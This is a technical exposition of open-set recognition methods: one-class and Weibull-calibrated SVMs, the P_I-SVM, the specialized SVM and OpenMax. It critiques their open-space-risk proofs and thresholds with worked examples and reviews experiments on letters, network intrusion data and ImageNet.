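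The premise of the theorem is also hard to meet. Projecting the plane of the earlier example onto its first axis sends the point (10, 500), which lies in open space, to the same point as the centre of B. If the outer ball is large, the projection of open space therefore covers the whole range of the data, and a classifier on the projected line that accepts any interval in that range also accepts projected open space.

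A nonlinear transformation can make an infinite open space risk finite without changing the classifier's decisions. Applying the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-x})$ to each coordinate turns the infinite plane into a square of area 1, and the half-plane that the simple linear classifier accepts becomes half of that square. The centre of B moves to (0.99995, 0.5) and the remote point (1000, 0) to (1, 0.5) after rounding, so they are now close together. A deep network learns its own coordinates, often with functions of this kind, so a bound on volume in its feature space need not hold for the images it receives.

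One formulation of anomaly detection makes the choice explicit. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* starts from a known reference distribution $\mu$ and an unknown distribution $Q$ that has a density $h$ relative to $\mu$. The aim is to find the set where $h$ exceeds a level $\rho$, and points outside it count as anomalous. Changing $\mu$ changes $h$ and therefore the set. One possible $\mu$ is ordinary volume inside a ball, scaled to total 1. Someone who knows how unusual inputs arise in a particular application could choose a better one, but the principle of indifference doesn't help them choose it.

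## One-class support vector machines and the Weibull-calibrated SVM

The slab of the 1-vs-Set machine is unbounded, but an SVM with a curved boundary can enclose a class on every side. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues published such a machine, the one-class SVM, in 2001. In *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (2014), Scheirer, Jain and Boult combined it with an ordinary two-class SVM and calibrated the scores with Weibull curves to create the Weibull-calibrated SVM, or W-SVM. Its accepted region is provably bounded, but the proof relies on the one-class SVM, not on extreme value theory.

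### Enclosing one class

The one-class SVM trains on $m$ examples $x_1,\dots,x_m$ of a single class and no negative examples. It treats the origin as the only member of the opposing class and looks for the plane that separates the training examples from the origin with the widest margin. A few examples may fall on the wrong side, at a price:

$$\min_{w,\xi,\rho}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+\frac{1}{\nu m}\sum_{i=1}^m\xi_i-\rho\qquad\text{subject to}\quad w^{T}\phi(x_i)\ge\rho-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge0 .$$

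Here $\phi$ maps an input into the space where the plane lies, $\rho$ is the plane's offset, and $\xi_i$ is the amount by which example $i$ falls short of it. The user chooses $\nu$ between 0 and 1. The solution is a weighted sum over the training examples, so the score of a new input is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m\alpha_iK(x_i,x)-\rho,\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le\frac{1}{\nu m},\qquad \sum_{i=1}^m\alpha_i=1 ,$$

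where the kernel $K(x,x')=\phi(x)^{T}\phi(x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs. The machine accepts $x$ if $f(x)\ge0$. Training examples with a positive weight are called support vectors.

Every training outlier, meaning an example on the wrong side of the plane, has the maximum weight, $1/(\nu m)$. Because the weights sum to one and none exceeds this maximum, at most $\nu m$ examples can be outliers and at least $\nu m$ must be support vectors. With 1,000 examples and $\nu=0.05$, the maximum weight is 0.02, so at most 50 examples can be outliers. A designer can therefore use $\nu$ to cap the share of false rejections in the training set before seeing any scores. Applying this cap to new members of the class requires a separate generalization bound, and $\nu$ does not limit the number of missed novelties.

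With the linear kernel $K(x,x')=x^{T}x'$, the score is $w^{T}x-\rho$ and the accepted region is a half-space, as Scheirer and colleagues noted in 2013. For class B of the running example and a small $\nu$, the boundary lies near the line where the first coordinate equals 3, and the machine accepts everything to the right of the boundary, including (1000, 0).

The Gaussian kernel, also called the RBF kernel, is $K(x,x')=e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2}$. It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards zero with distance, at a rate set by $\gamma$. Let $d(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example. No kernel value in the sum can exceed $e^{-\gamma d(x)^2}$, and the weights sum to one, so

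$$\sum_{i=1}^m\alpha_iK(x_i,x)\le e^{-\gamma d(x)^2}.$$

The machine accepts an input only if its sum is at least $\rho$. This threshold is positive because it equals the sum at a training example on the boundary. Every accepted input therefore lies within $\sqrt{\ln(1/\rho)/\gamma}$ of some training example. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\rho=0.2$, that distance is 4.0 units. The machine rejects (1000, 0), and also (10, 5000), which the slab accepted.

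The drawback of training on one class is that nothing keeps the region away from the other known classes. Also in 2014, Jain, Scheirer and Boult illustrated this in *Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion* with two known classes and some unknown points. A Gaussian one-class SVM for the first class rejected the unknown points but accepted most of the second class. A two-class SVM with the same kernel separated the known classes but accepted the unknown points.

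### Scores that fade with distance

Scheirer and colleagues generalised the behaviour of the Gaussian one-class SVM into the compact abating probability (CAP) model, in which the probability of class membership decreases as a point moves from known data towards open space. A proof requires an upper bound on the score, so suppose that $M(x)\le A(d(x))$ at every $x$, where $A$ is a decreasing function that tends to zero.

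Suppose the classifier accepts $x$ only if $M(x)\ge\delta$, where $\delta$ is any positive threshold. Because $A$ tends to zero, there is a radius $r$ with $A(r)<\delta$. A point farther than $r$ from every training example scores below $\delta$, so the classifier rejects it. The accepted region therefore lies inside the union of $m$ balls of radius $r$ around the training examples, and its volume is at most $m$ times that of one ball. If the near region is the union of these balls, the open space risk is zero. If the near region uses smaller balls, the accepted open space still has finite volume.

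The score has to fall to zero, or at least below the threshold. The function $0.3+0.7e^{-d(x)}$ decreases with distance but stays above 0.3, so a threshold of 0.2 accepts the whole plane. Bendale and Boult extended the argument to sums of decreasing functions of distance. If the weights $c_i$ are non-negative and $g$ is decreasing, then $\sum_i c_i\,g(\|x-x_i\|)\le(\sum_i c_i)\,g(d(x))$. This bound has the required form whenever $g$ tends to zero.

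The theorem holds for every positive threshold, so it does not help choose one. For a Gaussian kernel sum with $\gamma=0.1$, a threshold of 0.5 keeps accepted points within 2.6 units of a training example, while a threshold of 0.001 keeps them within 8.3 units. In 16 dimensions, a ball with the larger radius has about a hundred million times the volume of one with the smaller radius.

### The W-SVM step by step

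For each known class $y$, the W-SVM trains a one-class SVM on the examples of $y$ and a two-class SVM that separates $y$ from all the other known classes together (one-vs-all). Both use Gaussian kernels. Geng and colleagues describe how the method combines them.

The one-class SVM first gives a new input a probability $P_O(y\mid x)$. If this probability does not exceed a first threshold $\delta_\tau$, fixed at 0.001, the one-class SVM rules out class $y$ for that input. Otherwise, the two-class SVM gives the input a score $s$.

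Two Weibull curves then turn $s$ into probabilities. The first describes the lower tail of the scores of the positive training examples, those closest to the decision boundary:

$$P_\eta(y\mid x)=1-\exp\left\{-\left(\frac{s-\tau_\eta}{\lambda_\eta}\right)^{\kappa_\eta}\right\}.$$

The second describes the upper tail of the negative examples' scores. Reversing the sign turns those large scores into small ones, so a Weibull for minima applies again, and its complement estimates the probability that the input does not come from a known negative class:

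$$P_\psi(y\mid x)=\exp\left\{-\left(\frac{-s-\tau_\psi}{\lambda_\psi}\right)^{\kappa_\psi}\right\},$$

with the value 1 once $-s$ is at or below $\tau_\psi$. The W-SVM multiplies the two and picks the class with the largest product among those whose gate is open. If that product is below a second threshold $\delta_R$, it rejects the input as unknown.

Suppose the positive fit has shift −0.2, scale 0.8 and shape 2, and the negative fit has shift −0.1, scale 0.9 and shape 2. A score of 0.6 gives $P_\eta=0.63$ and $P_\psi=1$, so the product is 0.63. A score of 0, which is on the two-class SVM's boundary, gives $P_\eta=0.061$ and $P_\psi=0.988$, so the product is 0.060.

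The ordinary Weibull is better justified here than for large distances from a class centre, because both fits use the smallest values of a sample. For the most extreme scores, which lie near the lower endpoint, $1-e^{-u^{\kappa}}$ is close to $u^{\kappa}$, the power law that the threshold theorem gives for such a tail. The two differ more at scores farther from the endpoint.

Both factors rise with $s$ and neither depends on how far the input lies from the data, so any input with a high score gets a high product. Only the gate is a CAP model in the sense of the theorem. Mendes Júnior and colleagues also attribute the W-SVM's bounded region entirely to its one-class model, not to extreme value theory.

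### A threshold that needs the number of unknown classes

Scheirer and colleagues recommend setting the second threshold to half the openness of the problem, $\delta_R=0.5\times\text{openness}$. Openness depends on the number of classes in the test. With 15 training classes, the same 15 to recognise, and 26 in testing,

$$\delta_R=0.5\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{2\times15}{26+15}}\right)=0.5\times0.145=0.072 .$$

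The 15 known classes and the trained classifier stay the same in every column below.

| Classes in the test | 15 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown classes | 0 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 85 | 985 |
| Recommended threshold | 0 | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.072 | 0.245 | 0.414 |

Geng and colleagues point out that the rule requires the designer to know how many unknown classes will appear, a number that open-set recognition assumes is unknown. They also question giving every known class the same threshold, since the classes may be distributed quite differently in feature space.

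The rule also gives reason to doubt that the W-SVM's scores are calibrated. A calibrated probability of 0.07 would mean that about 7% of the inputs with this value belong to the class. One could then derive the threshold from the losses assigned to errors and rejections. By Chow's rule, rejecting below 0.072 is optimal when the loss from a rejection is 0.928 times the loss from a wrong answer, and almost nobody would build a reject option if rejecting were nearly as bad as answering wrongly. The recommended threshold does not depend on these losses, and it changes when someone adds a class to the test, even though the classifier and the input stay the same. In practice, the W-SVM's product is a score with a cut-off tuned to the test. The Weibull fits may well calibrate the choice between known classes, but the share of unknown inputs among those with a given score depends on data that were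 not used in any fit.

Jain and colleagues use the same threshold and justify it as the prior probability of an unknown input, assuming that all classes are equally likely. But if 11 of 26 classes are unknown, that prior is 11/26, or 0.42, almost six times the value the formula gives.

### Probability of inclusion without a gate

Jain and colleagues' $P_I$-SVM drops both the gate and the negative fit. It trains a one-vs-all SVM with a Gaussian kernel for each class, scores the class's own training examples, discards scores of zero or less, and fits a Weibull distribution to the smallest remaining scores. The fitted curve, multiplied by the prior probability of the class, is the "probability of inclusion". The classifier picks the class with the highest value and rejects the input if that value is too low. Jain and colleagues leave the result unnormalised because normalising it with Bayes'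 theorem would require a sum over all classes, including unknown ones.

They also tried to find a principled way to set the tail size, which earlier work had chosen as an arbitrary percentage of the data. In their experience, increasing the tail from 5% to 20% could change recognition accuracy by 15 to 20%, with some models needing the smaller tail and others the larger, and cross-validation gave unstable results. Their rule ties the tail size to the complexity of the boundary by setting it to 1.5 times the number of positive support vectors, with a minimum of three. They found that any factor between 1.25 and 2.5 worked well.

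The rule is convenient but doesn't always select a tail. In the letter-recognition data, an average of 33% of training examples were support vectors, with a range of 19% to 59%. If the same shares hold within each positive class, the fit uses about half of the class on average and nearly 90% at the top of the range, and the limit theorems for extremes do not cover a fit to that much of the data.

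Without the gate, the $P_I$-SVM also has no general proof of a bounded region. The two-class SVM's score is

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m y_i\alpha_iK(x_i,x)+b ,$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ for positive and $-1$ for negative examples and $b$ is a constant called the bias. Far from all the training data every Gaussian kernel value is close to zero, so the whole sum vanishes and $s(x)$ tends to $b$. Any continuous, increasing calibration curve $g$ therefore tends to $g(b)$. If $g(b)$ is below the rejection threshold, the classifier rejects everything beyond some distance. If $g(b)$ is above it, the classifier accepts everything beyond some distance, in all directions.

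With a Weibull of shift 0, scale 1 and shape 2, and no class priors, a bias of 0.25 gives remote points a probability of inclusion of 0.061. This is below the recommended threshold of 0.072 for a test with 26 classes, so the accepted region is bounded. With 20 classes, the recommended threshold falls to 0.037, and the same trained machine accepts an unbounded region. Mendes Júnior and colleagues state that the accepted region can be unbounded when the bias lies within the range of scores used to fit the Weibull. One line of code is enough to check this for any single trained model.

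### The sign of the bias

An uncalibrated SVM accepts an input when $s(x)>0$, so remote inputs follow the sign of the bias. Mendes Júnior and colleagues prove that a Gaussian-kernel SVM has a bounded accepted region if and only if $b$ is negative. One can also say how large the region may be. Dropping the negative examples from the sum can only raise it, so

$$s(x)\le A_+\,e^{-\gamma d_+(x)^2}+b ,$$

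where $A_+$ is the total weight of the positive examples and $d_+(x)$ the distance to the nearest of them. If $b<0$, an accepted input must lie within $\sqrt{\ln(A_+/|b|)/\gamma}$ of a positive training example. With $A_+=10$ and $\gamma=0.1$, this radius is 5.5 for $b=-0.5$, 8.3 for $b=-0.01$ and 12.7 for $b=-0.000001$. A bias barely below zero is enough for a modest radius.

The proof of the "only if" part omits the case $b=0$, where the equivalence can fail. Suppose a positive example with weight 2 lies at 0 on a line, and negative examples with weight 1 each lie at −1 and 1. Far out on either side, the nearest example is negative and dominates the sum, so the region is bounded even though the bias is zero. With other arrangements of the data, it would be unbounded.

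Their repair, the specialized SVM (SSVM), adds the bias to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_{i=1}^m\xi_i+\lambda b .$$

The constant $C$ sets the penalty for margin violations, and a larger $\lambda$ lowers the bias. In the dual problem, which the software solves, the only change is that $\sum_i\alpha_iy_i$ must equal $\lambda$ instead of zero. Mendes Júnior and colleagues prove that for $C\ge1$ some admissible $\lambda$ makes the bias negative. They choose $\lambda$ by a search on validation data and discard every model whose bias is zero or more. They have no proof that the chosen $\lambda$ will also give a negative bias on the full training set. If it didn't, they could retrain with a larger $\lambda$, but they never had to.

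They also counted how often an ordinary SVM needs the repair. Over 22 data sets, 98.5% of the one-vs-all classifiers already had a negative bias. Their informal explanation is that the negative examples come from several classes and tend to surround the positive ones. For classifiers trained on pairs of classes, the figure was 50.3%. A figure near 50% is expected because swapping the labels of a pair flips the sign of the bias.

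A multi-class system is unbounded if any one of its classifiers is. If each classifier independently has a 1.5% chance of being unbounded, a system with 12 known classes has a 17% chance of containing at least one unbounded classifier, so boundedness is worth checking. But on the letters, the MNIST handwritten digits and the network attacks described below, Mendes Júnior and colleagues found a negative bias, and therefore a bounded region, in more than 99% of the one-vs-all classifiers. This weakens the common explanation that ordinary SVMs do poorly on unknown classes because their regions are unbounded. Where an SVM with a nearly always bounded region accepts many unknown inputs, those inputs must mostly lie inside the bounded region, and guaranteeing a bounded region would not have excluded them.

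### Fifteen letters known, eleven unknown

The standard small test for these methods is OLETTER, an open-set version of a data set with 20,000 examples of the 26 capital letters, each described by 16 numbers. Jain and colleagues, who set out the protocol, choose 15 letters at random for training, test on those 15 plus up to 11 others, and average the F-measure over 20 random choices. They count a rejected known letter as a miss and an accepted unknown letter as a false positive.

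A simple baseline for the F-measure here is a classifier that names every known letter correctly and never rejects anything. If the test has equally many examples of each letter, this classifier scores $30/41=0.73$ with all 26 letters in the test. In general it scores $(1-\text{openness})^2$, provided that the training classes are the ones to recognise. A method must beat this score to show that its rejections help more than they hurt, at least against a perfect closed-set classifier. The test is also fairly mild, since its openness never exceeds 14.5%, compared with 82% in the hardest of the 2013 object tests.

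Scheirer and colleagues found the W-SVM significantly better than the best earlier methods at open-set character recognition and object detection. Jain and colleagues report that the $P_I$-SVM beat every method they compared it with on OLETTER and on a similar test with six of the ten digits known, and that it was more stable as openness grew. Their comparison did not include the W-SVM. On the 2013 object test, the $P_I$-SVM's F-measure was 12% to 22% higher than that of the 1-vs-Set machine. The $P_I$-SVM also clearly beat a version of the same method built on one-class SVMs, so the known negative classes help it reject unknown ones.

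The comparison used the same threshold, half the openness, for every method that produces a probability, and this favours the Weibull fits. Platt calibration, the usual alternative, fits a logistic curve to the SVM's scores. This curve normally passes 0.5 near the decision boundary, so a threshold of 0.072 accepts inputs well on the negative side. A Weibull fitted only to positive scores reaches zero near the boundary, so the same threshold accepts only inputs with positive scores. A fairer test would have tuned each method's threshold to the same rate of false rejections.

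Mendes Júnior and colleagues later tuned every method in their comparison using a search that holds out some known classes as stand-ins for unknown ones. They tested 3, 6, 9 and 12 known classes, with ten random selections of classes for each number, and the SSVM ranked first on most of six measures. The $P_I$-SVM, which does not guarantee a bounded region, and the Extreme Value Machine, which does, both followed closely, and the guarantee was a poor predictor of a method's rank.

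### Network attacks

In *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization*, Cruz, Coleman and colleagues (2017) tested the W-SVM on KDD Cup '99, a set of network connections described by 41 features. They used it to identify the individual type of attack, whereas the usual task is to tell attacks from normal traffic or to name one of a few broad categories. At the level of individual types, the test set contains attacks that never occur in training. After removing duplicates, they had about 1.07 million training records and 77,216 test records. They then reduced the two most common training classes by a factor of 100 and dropped classes with fewer than 20 examples.

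Cruz and colleagues compared the W-SVM with a Gaussian-kernel SVM under Platt calibration. With no rejection, and every unknown attack counted as an error, the SVM classified 91.1% of the records correctly and the W-SVM 90.1%. With rejection thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3, both reached 91.5%. More than 95% of the test records came from known classes, so performance on unknown records has little effect on overall accuracy. They therefore weighted the accuracy on known and unknown records separately. The SVM was slightly ahead when unknown records had no weight, and the W-SVM overtook it once their weight reached about 7%.

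At that crossing point, unknown records have a weight of 7%, so the W-SVM's advantage on them must be about 13 times as large as its disadvantage on known records. If it was one percentage point worse on known records, for example, it must have been about 13 points better on unknown ones. That would be a good tradeoff for a network operator who fears new attacks.

It is less clear whether the gain came from the bound on open space risk, as Cruz and colleagues suggest. They scaled all features to lie between 0 and 1 and chose $\gamma=0.1$. Two records can then differ by at most 1 in each of 41 features, so every kernel value is at least $e^{-4.1}$, or about 0.017. If the one-class gate uses the same $\gamma$ and compares the kernel sum itself with 0.001, it accepts every possible record, even though the accepted region is bounded, as the theorem states. The better rejection of unknown attacks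 would then come from the Weibull curves, for which there is no such theorem.

Cruz and colleagues call their results a check of the theory, not an assessment of a deployable system, because the data are old and no longer resemble modern traffic. They also note that a classifier that works as intended will send new kinds of harmless traffic to a human analyst along with new attacks, since both are unknown, and no choice of threshold can solve this problem.

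## OpenMax and rejection in deep networks

Unlike a support vector machine, a deep network learns its own features. Its final step, softmax, has no option for "none of these". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) replaces softmax with OpenMax, which measures how far an input lies from the centre of each likely class and moves part of that class's score to an extra class called "unknown". The paper also gives a proof that OpenMax limits open space risk, but the proof does not hold when a network produces negative scores.

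### Why softmax names a known class

A network with $N$ known classes computes one number per class, its activation. Softmax converts the activations $v_1,\dots,v_N$ into probabilities:

$$P(y=j\mid x)=\frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^N e^{v_i}} .$$

Softmax probabilities add up to one over the $N$ known classes, so at least one class always gets $1/N$ or more. The probabilities depend only on the differences between activations. With three classes, the activations (10, 1, 1) give the first class a probability of 0.9998, and so do (0, −9, −9). A class can therefore get a high probability because its own activation is high or because the others are very low. Bendale and Boult saw large regions of very low activation in fooling images, and they think many of these images probably get high probabilities in the second way.

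A threshold on the largest probability rejects an input only when the network assigns no class a high probability. According to Bendale and Boult, this happens for only a small fraction of unknown inputs.

### One mean and one Weibull curve per class

OpenMax leaves the trained network unchanged and adds a calibration step. For each class $j$, it averages the activation vectors of the correctly classified training images to get a mean activation vector, $\mu_j$. It then uses libMR to fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances between those vectors and $\mu_j$.

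The distances compare whole vectors because activations for related classes rise together. A photograph of a great white shark also raises the activations for tiger sharks, hammerheads and whales, but not for baseballs, and the mean vector records this pattern. A fooling image that raises only the activation for "baseball" does not match the rest of the pattern. Bendale and Boult decided against fitting Weibull curves to the class scores themselves because fooling images can receive high scores despite being far from the training data.

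In their experiments, the vectors came from FC8, AlexNet's last fully connected layer, which has one output for each of 1,000 classes. The network processes ten crops of each image. Bendale and Boult computed a separate mean and Weibull fit for each class and crop, so the full model has 10,000 Weibull curves, each fitted to 20 distances. In the class with 1,224 usable distances, they excluded another 76 training images that the network had misclassified. Excluding such images gives a cleaner mean, but hard images probably lie farther from it than easy ones, so the fitted tail may be too short and cause the model to falsely reject hard images.

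### Moving activation to the unknown class

For a new input, OpenMax ranks the classes by activation and revises the $\alpha$ largest. Let $v_{(i)}$ be the activation at rank $i$, $d_{(i)}$ the input's distance from that class's mean, and $F_{(i)}$ the class's fitted Weibull function, which rises from 0 to 1 with distance. The weight for rank $i$ is

$$\omega_{(i)}=1-\frac{\alpha-i}{\alpha}\,F_{(i)}(d_{(i)}).$$

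The revised activation is $\hat v_{(i)}=\omega_{(i)}v_{(i)}$. Whatever the weights take away goes to the unknown class as a "pseudo-activation", so that the total stays the same:

$$\hat v_0=\sum_i v_i\,(1-\omega_i).$$

Softmax over the $N+1$ revised numbers gives the OpenMax probabilities. The program rejects the input if the unknown class has the largest probability, or if the largest probability is below a threshold $\epsilon$. Bendale and Boult kept this second test because an image of an unknown shark may lie too close to the mean of a known shark class to be detected by distance, yet have low activations.

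In an example with three classes, the mean activation vectors are (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and each class's fit has shift 2, scale 1 and shape 2. OpenMax revises all three classes, so the rank factors $(\alpha-i)/\alpha$ are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. An input with activations (10, 1, 1) is 7.1 units from the nearest mean, and every $F$ is 1 to ten decimal places. The first activation falls to 3.3, the second falls to 0.7, and the third stays at 1. The unknown class gets an activation of $\tfrac23\cdot10+\tfrac13\cdot1=7.0$ and a probability of 0.97, so OpenMax rejects an input that softmax assigned to the first class with near certainty.

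The formula printed in the paper is different. Bendale and Boult say that the weight uses the Weibull cumulative distribution function, but the algorithm in both published versions has only the exponential, $\exp\{\cdot\}$, instead of the full function, $1-\exp\{\cdot\}$. They also subtract the shift $\tau$ from the input itself, not from its distance to the mean. The missing "one minus" reverses the method. An implementation that follows the printed formula literally rejects an input exactly at the first class's mean, with a probability of 0.61 for "unknown", and accepts (10, 1, 1) with a probability of 0.9997 for the first class.

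### The nearest non-outlier classifier

The proof for OpenMax rests on two theorems that Bendale and Boult had proved in *Towards Open World Recognition* for a simpler classifier, the nearest non-outlier. It extends the nearest class mean classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closest mean after a learned linear transformation $W$. The extension adds a radius $\tau$ and scores class $i$ by

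$$\hat f_i(x)=\frac{\Gamma(\frac m2+1)}{\pi^{m/2}\tau^m}\left(1-\frac1\tau\,\|W^{T}x-W^{T}\mu_i\|\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions after the transformation. The score has its peak at the class mean and reaches zero at distance $\tau$. If no class has a positive score, the classifier rejects the input. The accepted region in the transformed space is thus a union of balls of radius $\tau$, one for each class, and is bounded by construction.

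Bendale and Boult intended the fraction in front of the score to make the score integrate to one. The fraction is the reciprocal of the ball's volume, but a cone-shaped score fills only $1/(m+1)$ of a cylinder with the same base and height, so the integral is $1/(m+1)$. The error changes no decisions, because all classes share the same factor and acceptance depends only on the score's sign.

They avoided softmax in this classifier because, even when applied to distances, it can give a point far from every mean a probability near 1 for the nearest class, as the linear classifier did for (1000, 0). They warned that the same applies to thresholds in convolutional networks and that not every classifier with a reject option meets the conditions of their theorems.

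Class means allow a new class to be added without retraining, by averaging its examples. Bendale and Boult tested this on ImageNet photographs, learning the transformation from 200 classes and then adding 300 more. They chose the radius by holding out some training classes as stand-ins for unknown ones. In a test with 500 known and 500 unknown classes, the nearest non-outlier's accuracy was almost 74% higher, in relative terms, than the plain nearest class mean classifier's. The plain version cannot reject anything, so it misclassifies every image from an unknown class, and much of the gain comes from simply having a reject option. When all the test classes were known, the two performed about equally well.

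### Where the OpenMax proof fails

The OpenMax theorem states that a network extended with OpenMax provides an open set recognition function, meaning one that manages open space risk. Bendale and Boult begin their proof with the Weibull function, which rises with distance from the class mean, and infer that $1-\omega_i$ falls with distance. They conclude that the $1-\omega_i$ terms "form the basis" for a CAP model, whose score falls towards zero away from the data. They then treat OpenMax as a weighted monotonic transformation of these terms, apply their two earlier theorems, and conclude that a threshold on the probability of "unknown" limits open space risk in activation space.

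The inference about $1-\omega_i$ holds only for the misprinted weight. With the correct weight, $1-\omega_{(i)}$ equals $\frac{\alpha-i}{\alpha}F_{(i)}$, which rises with distance. The inference is easy to repair by using $1-F_{(i)}$ instead, which falls to zero as distance grows.

The weighting is a more serious problem. Written out, the pseudo-activation is

$$\hat v_0=\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha}\frac{\alpha-i}{\alpha}\,F_{(i)}\,v_{(i)} ,$$

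so the activations serve as weights on the Weibull values. The theorem on sums of CAP models requires constant weights between 0 and 1. Activations vary with the input, can be larger than 1, and can be negative. A negative activation reverses the effect of distance: the farther an input lies from that class's mean, the less activation "unknown" receives. The second theorem does not help, because it covers only linear transformations.

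Neither paper tests this case, but the three-class example is enough to do so.

| Activations | Softmax probability of first class | Revised first activation | Unknown | OpenMax decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0), the first class's mean | 0.91 | 3 | 0 | first class, 0.87 |
| (10, 1, 1) | 0.9998 | 3.3 | 7.0 | unknown, 0.97 |
| (10, −20, −20) | 1.0000 | 3.3 | 0 | first class, 0.97 |
| (100, −200, −200) | 1.0000 | 33.3 | 0 | first class, 1.0000 |

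The input (10, −20, −20) is about 29 units from the nearest mean, much farther than (10, 1, 1). OpenMax still accepts it, because the 6.7 taken from the first class's activation and the −6.7 taken from the second's cancel out, leaving the activation for "unknown" at 0. Scaling the vector up keeps that activation at 0 while the first class's grows, so OpenMax assigns the first class a higher probability as the input moves away from all the data. No threshold below 1 on either probability prevents this. The accepted region is therefore unbounded, which contradicts the theorem.

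The example is not rare. When all three classes are revised and every $F$ is close to 1, the unknown class scores $(2v_{(1)}+v_{(2)})/3$ and the first class scores $v_{(1)}/3$. The unknown class therefore has the highest score only if the sum of the two largest activations, $v_{(1)}+v_{(2)}$, is positive. This sum is negative in a quarter of all directions in the three-dimensional activation space, and in each of these directions OpenMax accepts everything beyond some distance. By the 2013 ratio, the open space risk of such a region tends to 1 as the outer ball grows.

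The sign of an activation often has no meaning. Softmax gives the same probabilities when the same number is added to all activations, so training with softmax does not by itself determine where zero lies, though a penalty on large weights may. Suppose a second network's activations are those of the first minus 11. The class means shift by the same amount, so all Euclidean distances and Weibull values stay the same, as do the softmax probabilities. But (10, 1, 1) becomes (−1, −10, −10), which OpenMax now accepts with a probability of 0.97, and the first class's mean becomes (−8, −11, −11), which OpenMax now rejects with a probability of 0.96. OpenMax therefore reverses its decision on both inputs, even though the two networks are identical for ordinary classification.

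The theorem's conclusion holds if we also assume that no activation is ever negative and that OpenMax revises at least four classes. Far from all the means, the pseudo-activation then exceeds every revised activation by a margin that grows with distance, so the accepted region is bounded. But FC8 in AlexNet has no rectifier, the function that sets negative values to zero, so its outputs can be negative.

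The failure should be less common with 1,000 classes and ten revised. If the largest activation is 10, OpenMax assigns every large enough multiple of the vector to the top-ranked class only if the activations ranked second to ninth have a weighted average below about −2.2, with higher ranks weighted more. Bendale and Boult report that related classes respond together, so a real photograph will usually give several classes a high activation. A network with only a handful of dissimilar known classes lacks this protection, because its second-largest activation may often be negative.

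Before introducing OpenMax, Bendale and Boult considered a simpler rule that would have avoided the problem. It rejects an input whenever the top class's Weibull value exceeds a threshold. With Euclidean distance, this rule confines each class to a ball around its mean, whatever the signs of the activations. They decided against it because an absolute threshold is hard to calibrate when its best value depends on the unknown classes. OpenMax instead adjusts the scores continuously, but it still needs the threshold $\epsilon$ and lacks the bound that a distance threshold provides.

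No published work appears to discuss the negative-activation problem. It matters for later software such as pytorch-ood, a library of methods for detecting unusual inputs, whose OpenMax detector takes a network's raw activations. According to *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.openmax.torch*, the detector uses the pseudo-activation of the unknown class as its outlier score. By the published formula, (10, −20, −20) and all its larger multiples score 0, the same as an input exactly on the first class's mean. Setting negative activations to zero before the revision would make OpenMax reject (10, −20, −20), with revised activations of 6.7 for "unknown" and 3.3 for the first class.

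### Eighty thousand images

The main experiment used an AlexNet pretrained on the 1,000 classes of the 2012 ImageNet competition, with a top-1 accuracy of about 57.1%. The test set combined 50,000 validation images from these classes, 15,000 images from about 360 classes that the competition had dropped since 2010, and 15,000 fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues had generated the fooling images with an evolutionary algorithm or by gradient ascent on the pixels.

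Bendale and Boult chose the tail size, $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ using separate data that included images from unknown classes but no fooling images. A larger tail made OpenMax reject more unknown and fooling images, but with a tail of more than 20 distances it also rejected so many validation images that the F-measure fell. Revising ten classes worked best, and revising more made almost no difference.

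With these settings, OpenMax reached an F-measure of 0.595, and a 1-vs-Set machine trained on the same FC8 activations reached 0.407. That gap is a poor measure of how well OpenMax rejects, because the 1-vs-Set machine did worse than a network that rejects nothing. Such a network has an F-measure of about 0.53 in this test if it classifies 57.1% of the validation images correctly.

Softmax with its best threshold is a better baseline than the network without rejection. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than thresholded softmax (4.3% of the test set) and 9,847 more than the network without rejection (12.3%). These totals combine unknown classes with fooling images, which are made to exploit softmax, and Bendale and Boult found OpenMax much better at rejecting the fooling images. The gain over thresholded softmax equals 23% of the number of fooling images, so it could have come entirely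 from them. The result is good evidence that OpenMax detects fooling images, but weaker evidence that it detects new classes.

OpenMax labelled a subway train, from an unknown class, as a streetcar with a probability of 0.64, higher than softmax's 0.52. The two vehicles look alike, and their activation vectors are presumably similar too. OpenMax also rejected a photograph of a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, that softmax had identified correctly with a probability of 0.9991. Rejected validation images often contained several objects. In one that showed a lizard and a jeep, OpenMax rejected the lizard class for the full image but accepted each object when it was cropped separately.

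### From activations back to images

Even when the accepted region in activation space is bounded, the set of accepted images may not be. Let $g$ be the network's map from images to activation vectors and $A$ the accepted region. The classifier accepts every image $x$ for which $g(x)$ lies in $A$, and the definition of $A$ does not limit how many such images there are or what they look like. In the extreme case, if the network maps every image to the same point in $A$, the classifier accepts every image, however small $A$ is.

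Real networks also discard a great deal of information. The Caffe version of AlexNet takes crops of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 numbers, and reduces them to 1,000 activations at FC8. If the map from image to activations is smooth near an image and its outputs vary independently there, the image can change in 153,587 independent directions, at least in small steps, without changing the activations. Some of these changes may be invisible, but others could add up to a different picture.

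Bendale and Boult deliberately chose activation space, with good reason. Pixel distance is a poor guide to content. A photograph shifted slightly to one side can be far from the original, while an adversarial image that people can't tell from the original is very close to it but gets the wrong label. A bound on pixel distance would therefore exclude many true members of a class and admit adversarial images. This is why they worded the theorem's conclusion as a limit on risk "as measured in the AV feature space", where AV stands for activation vector.

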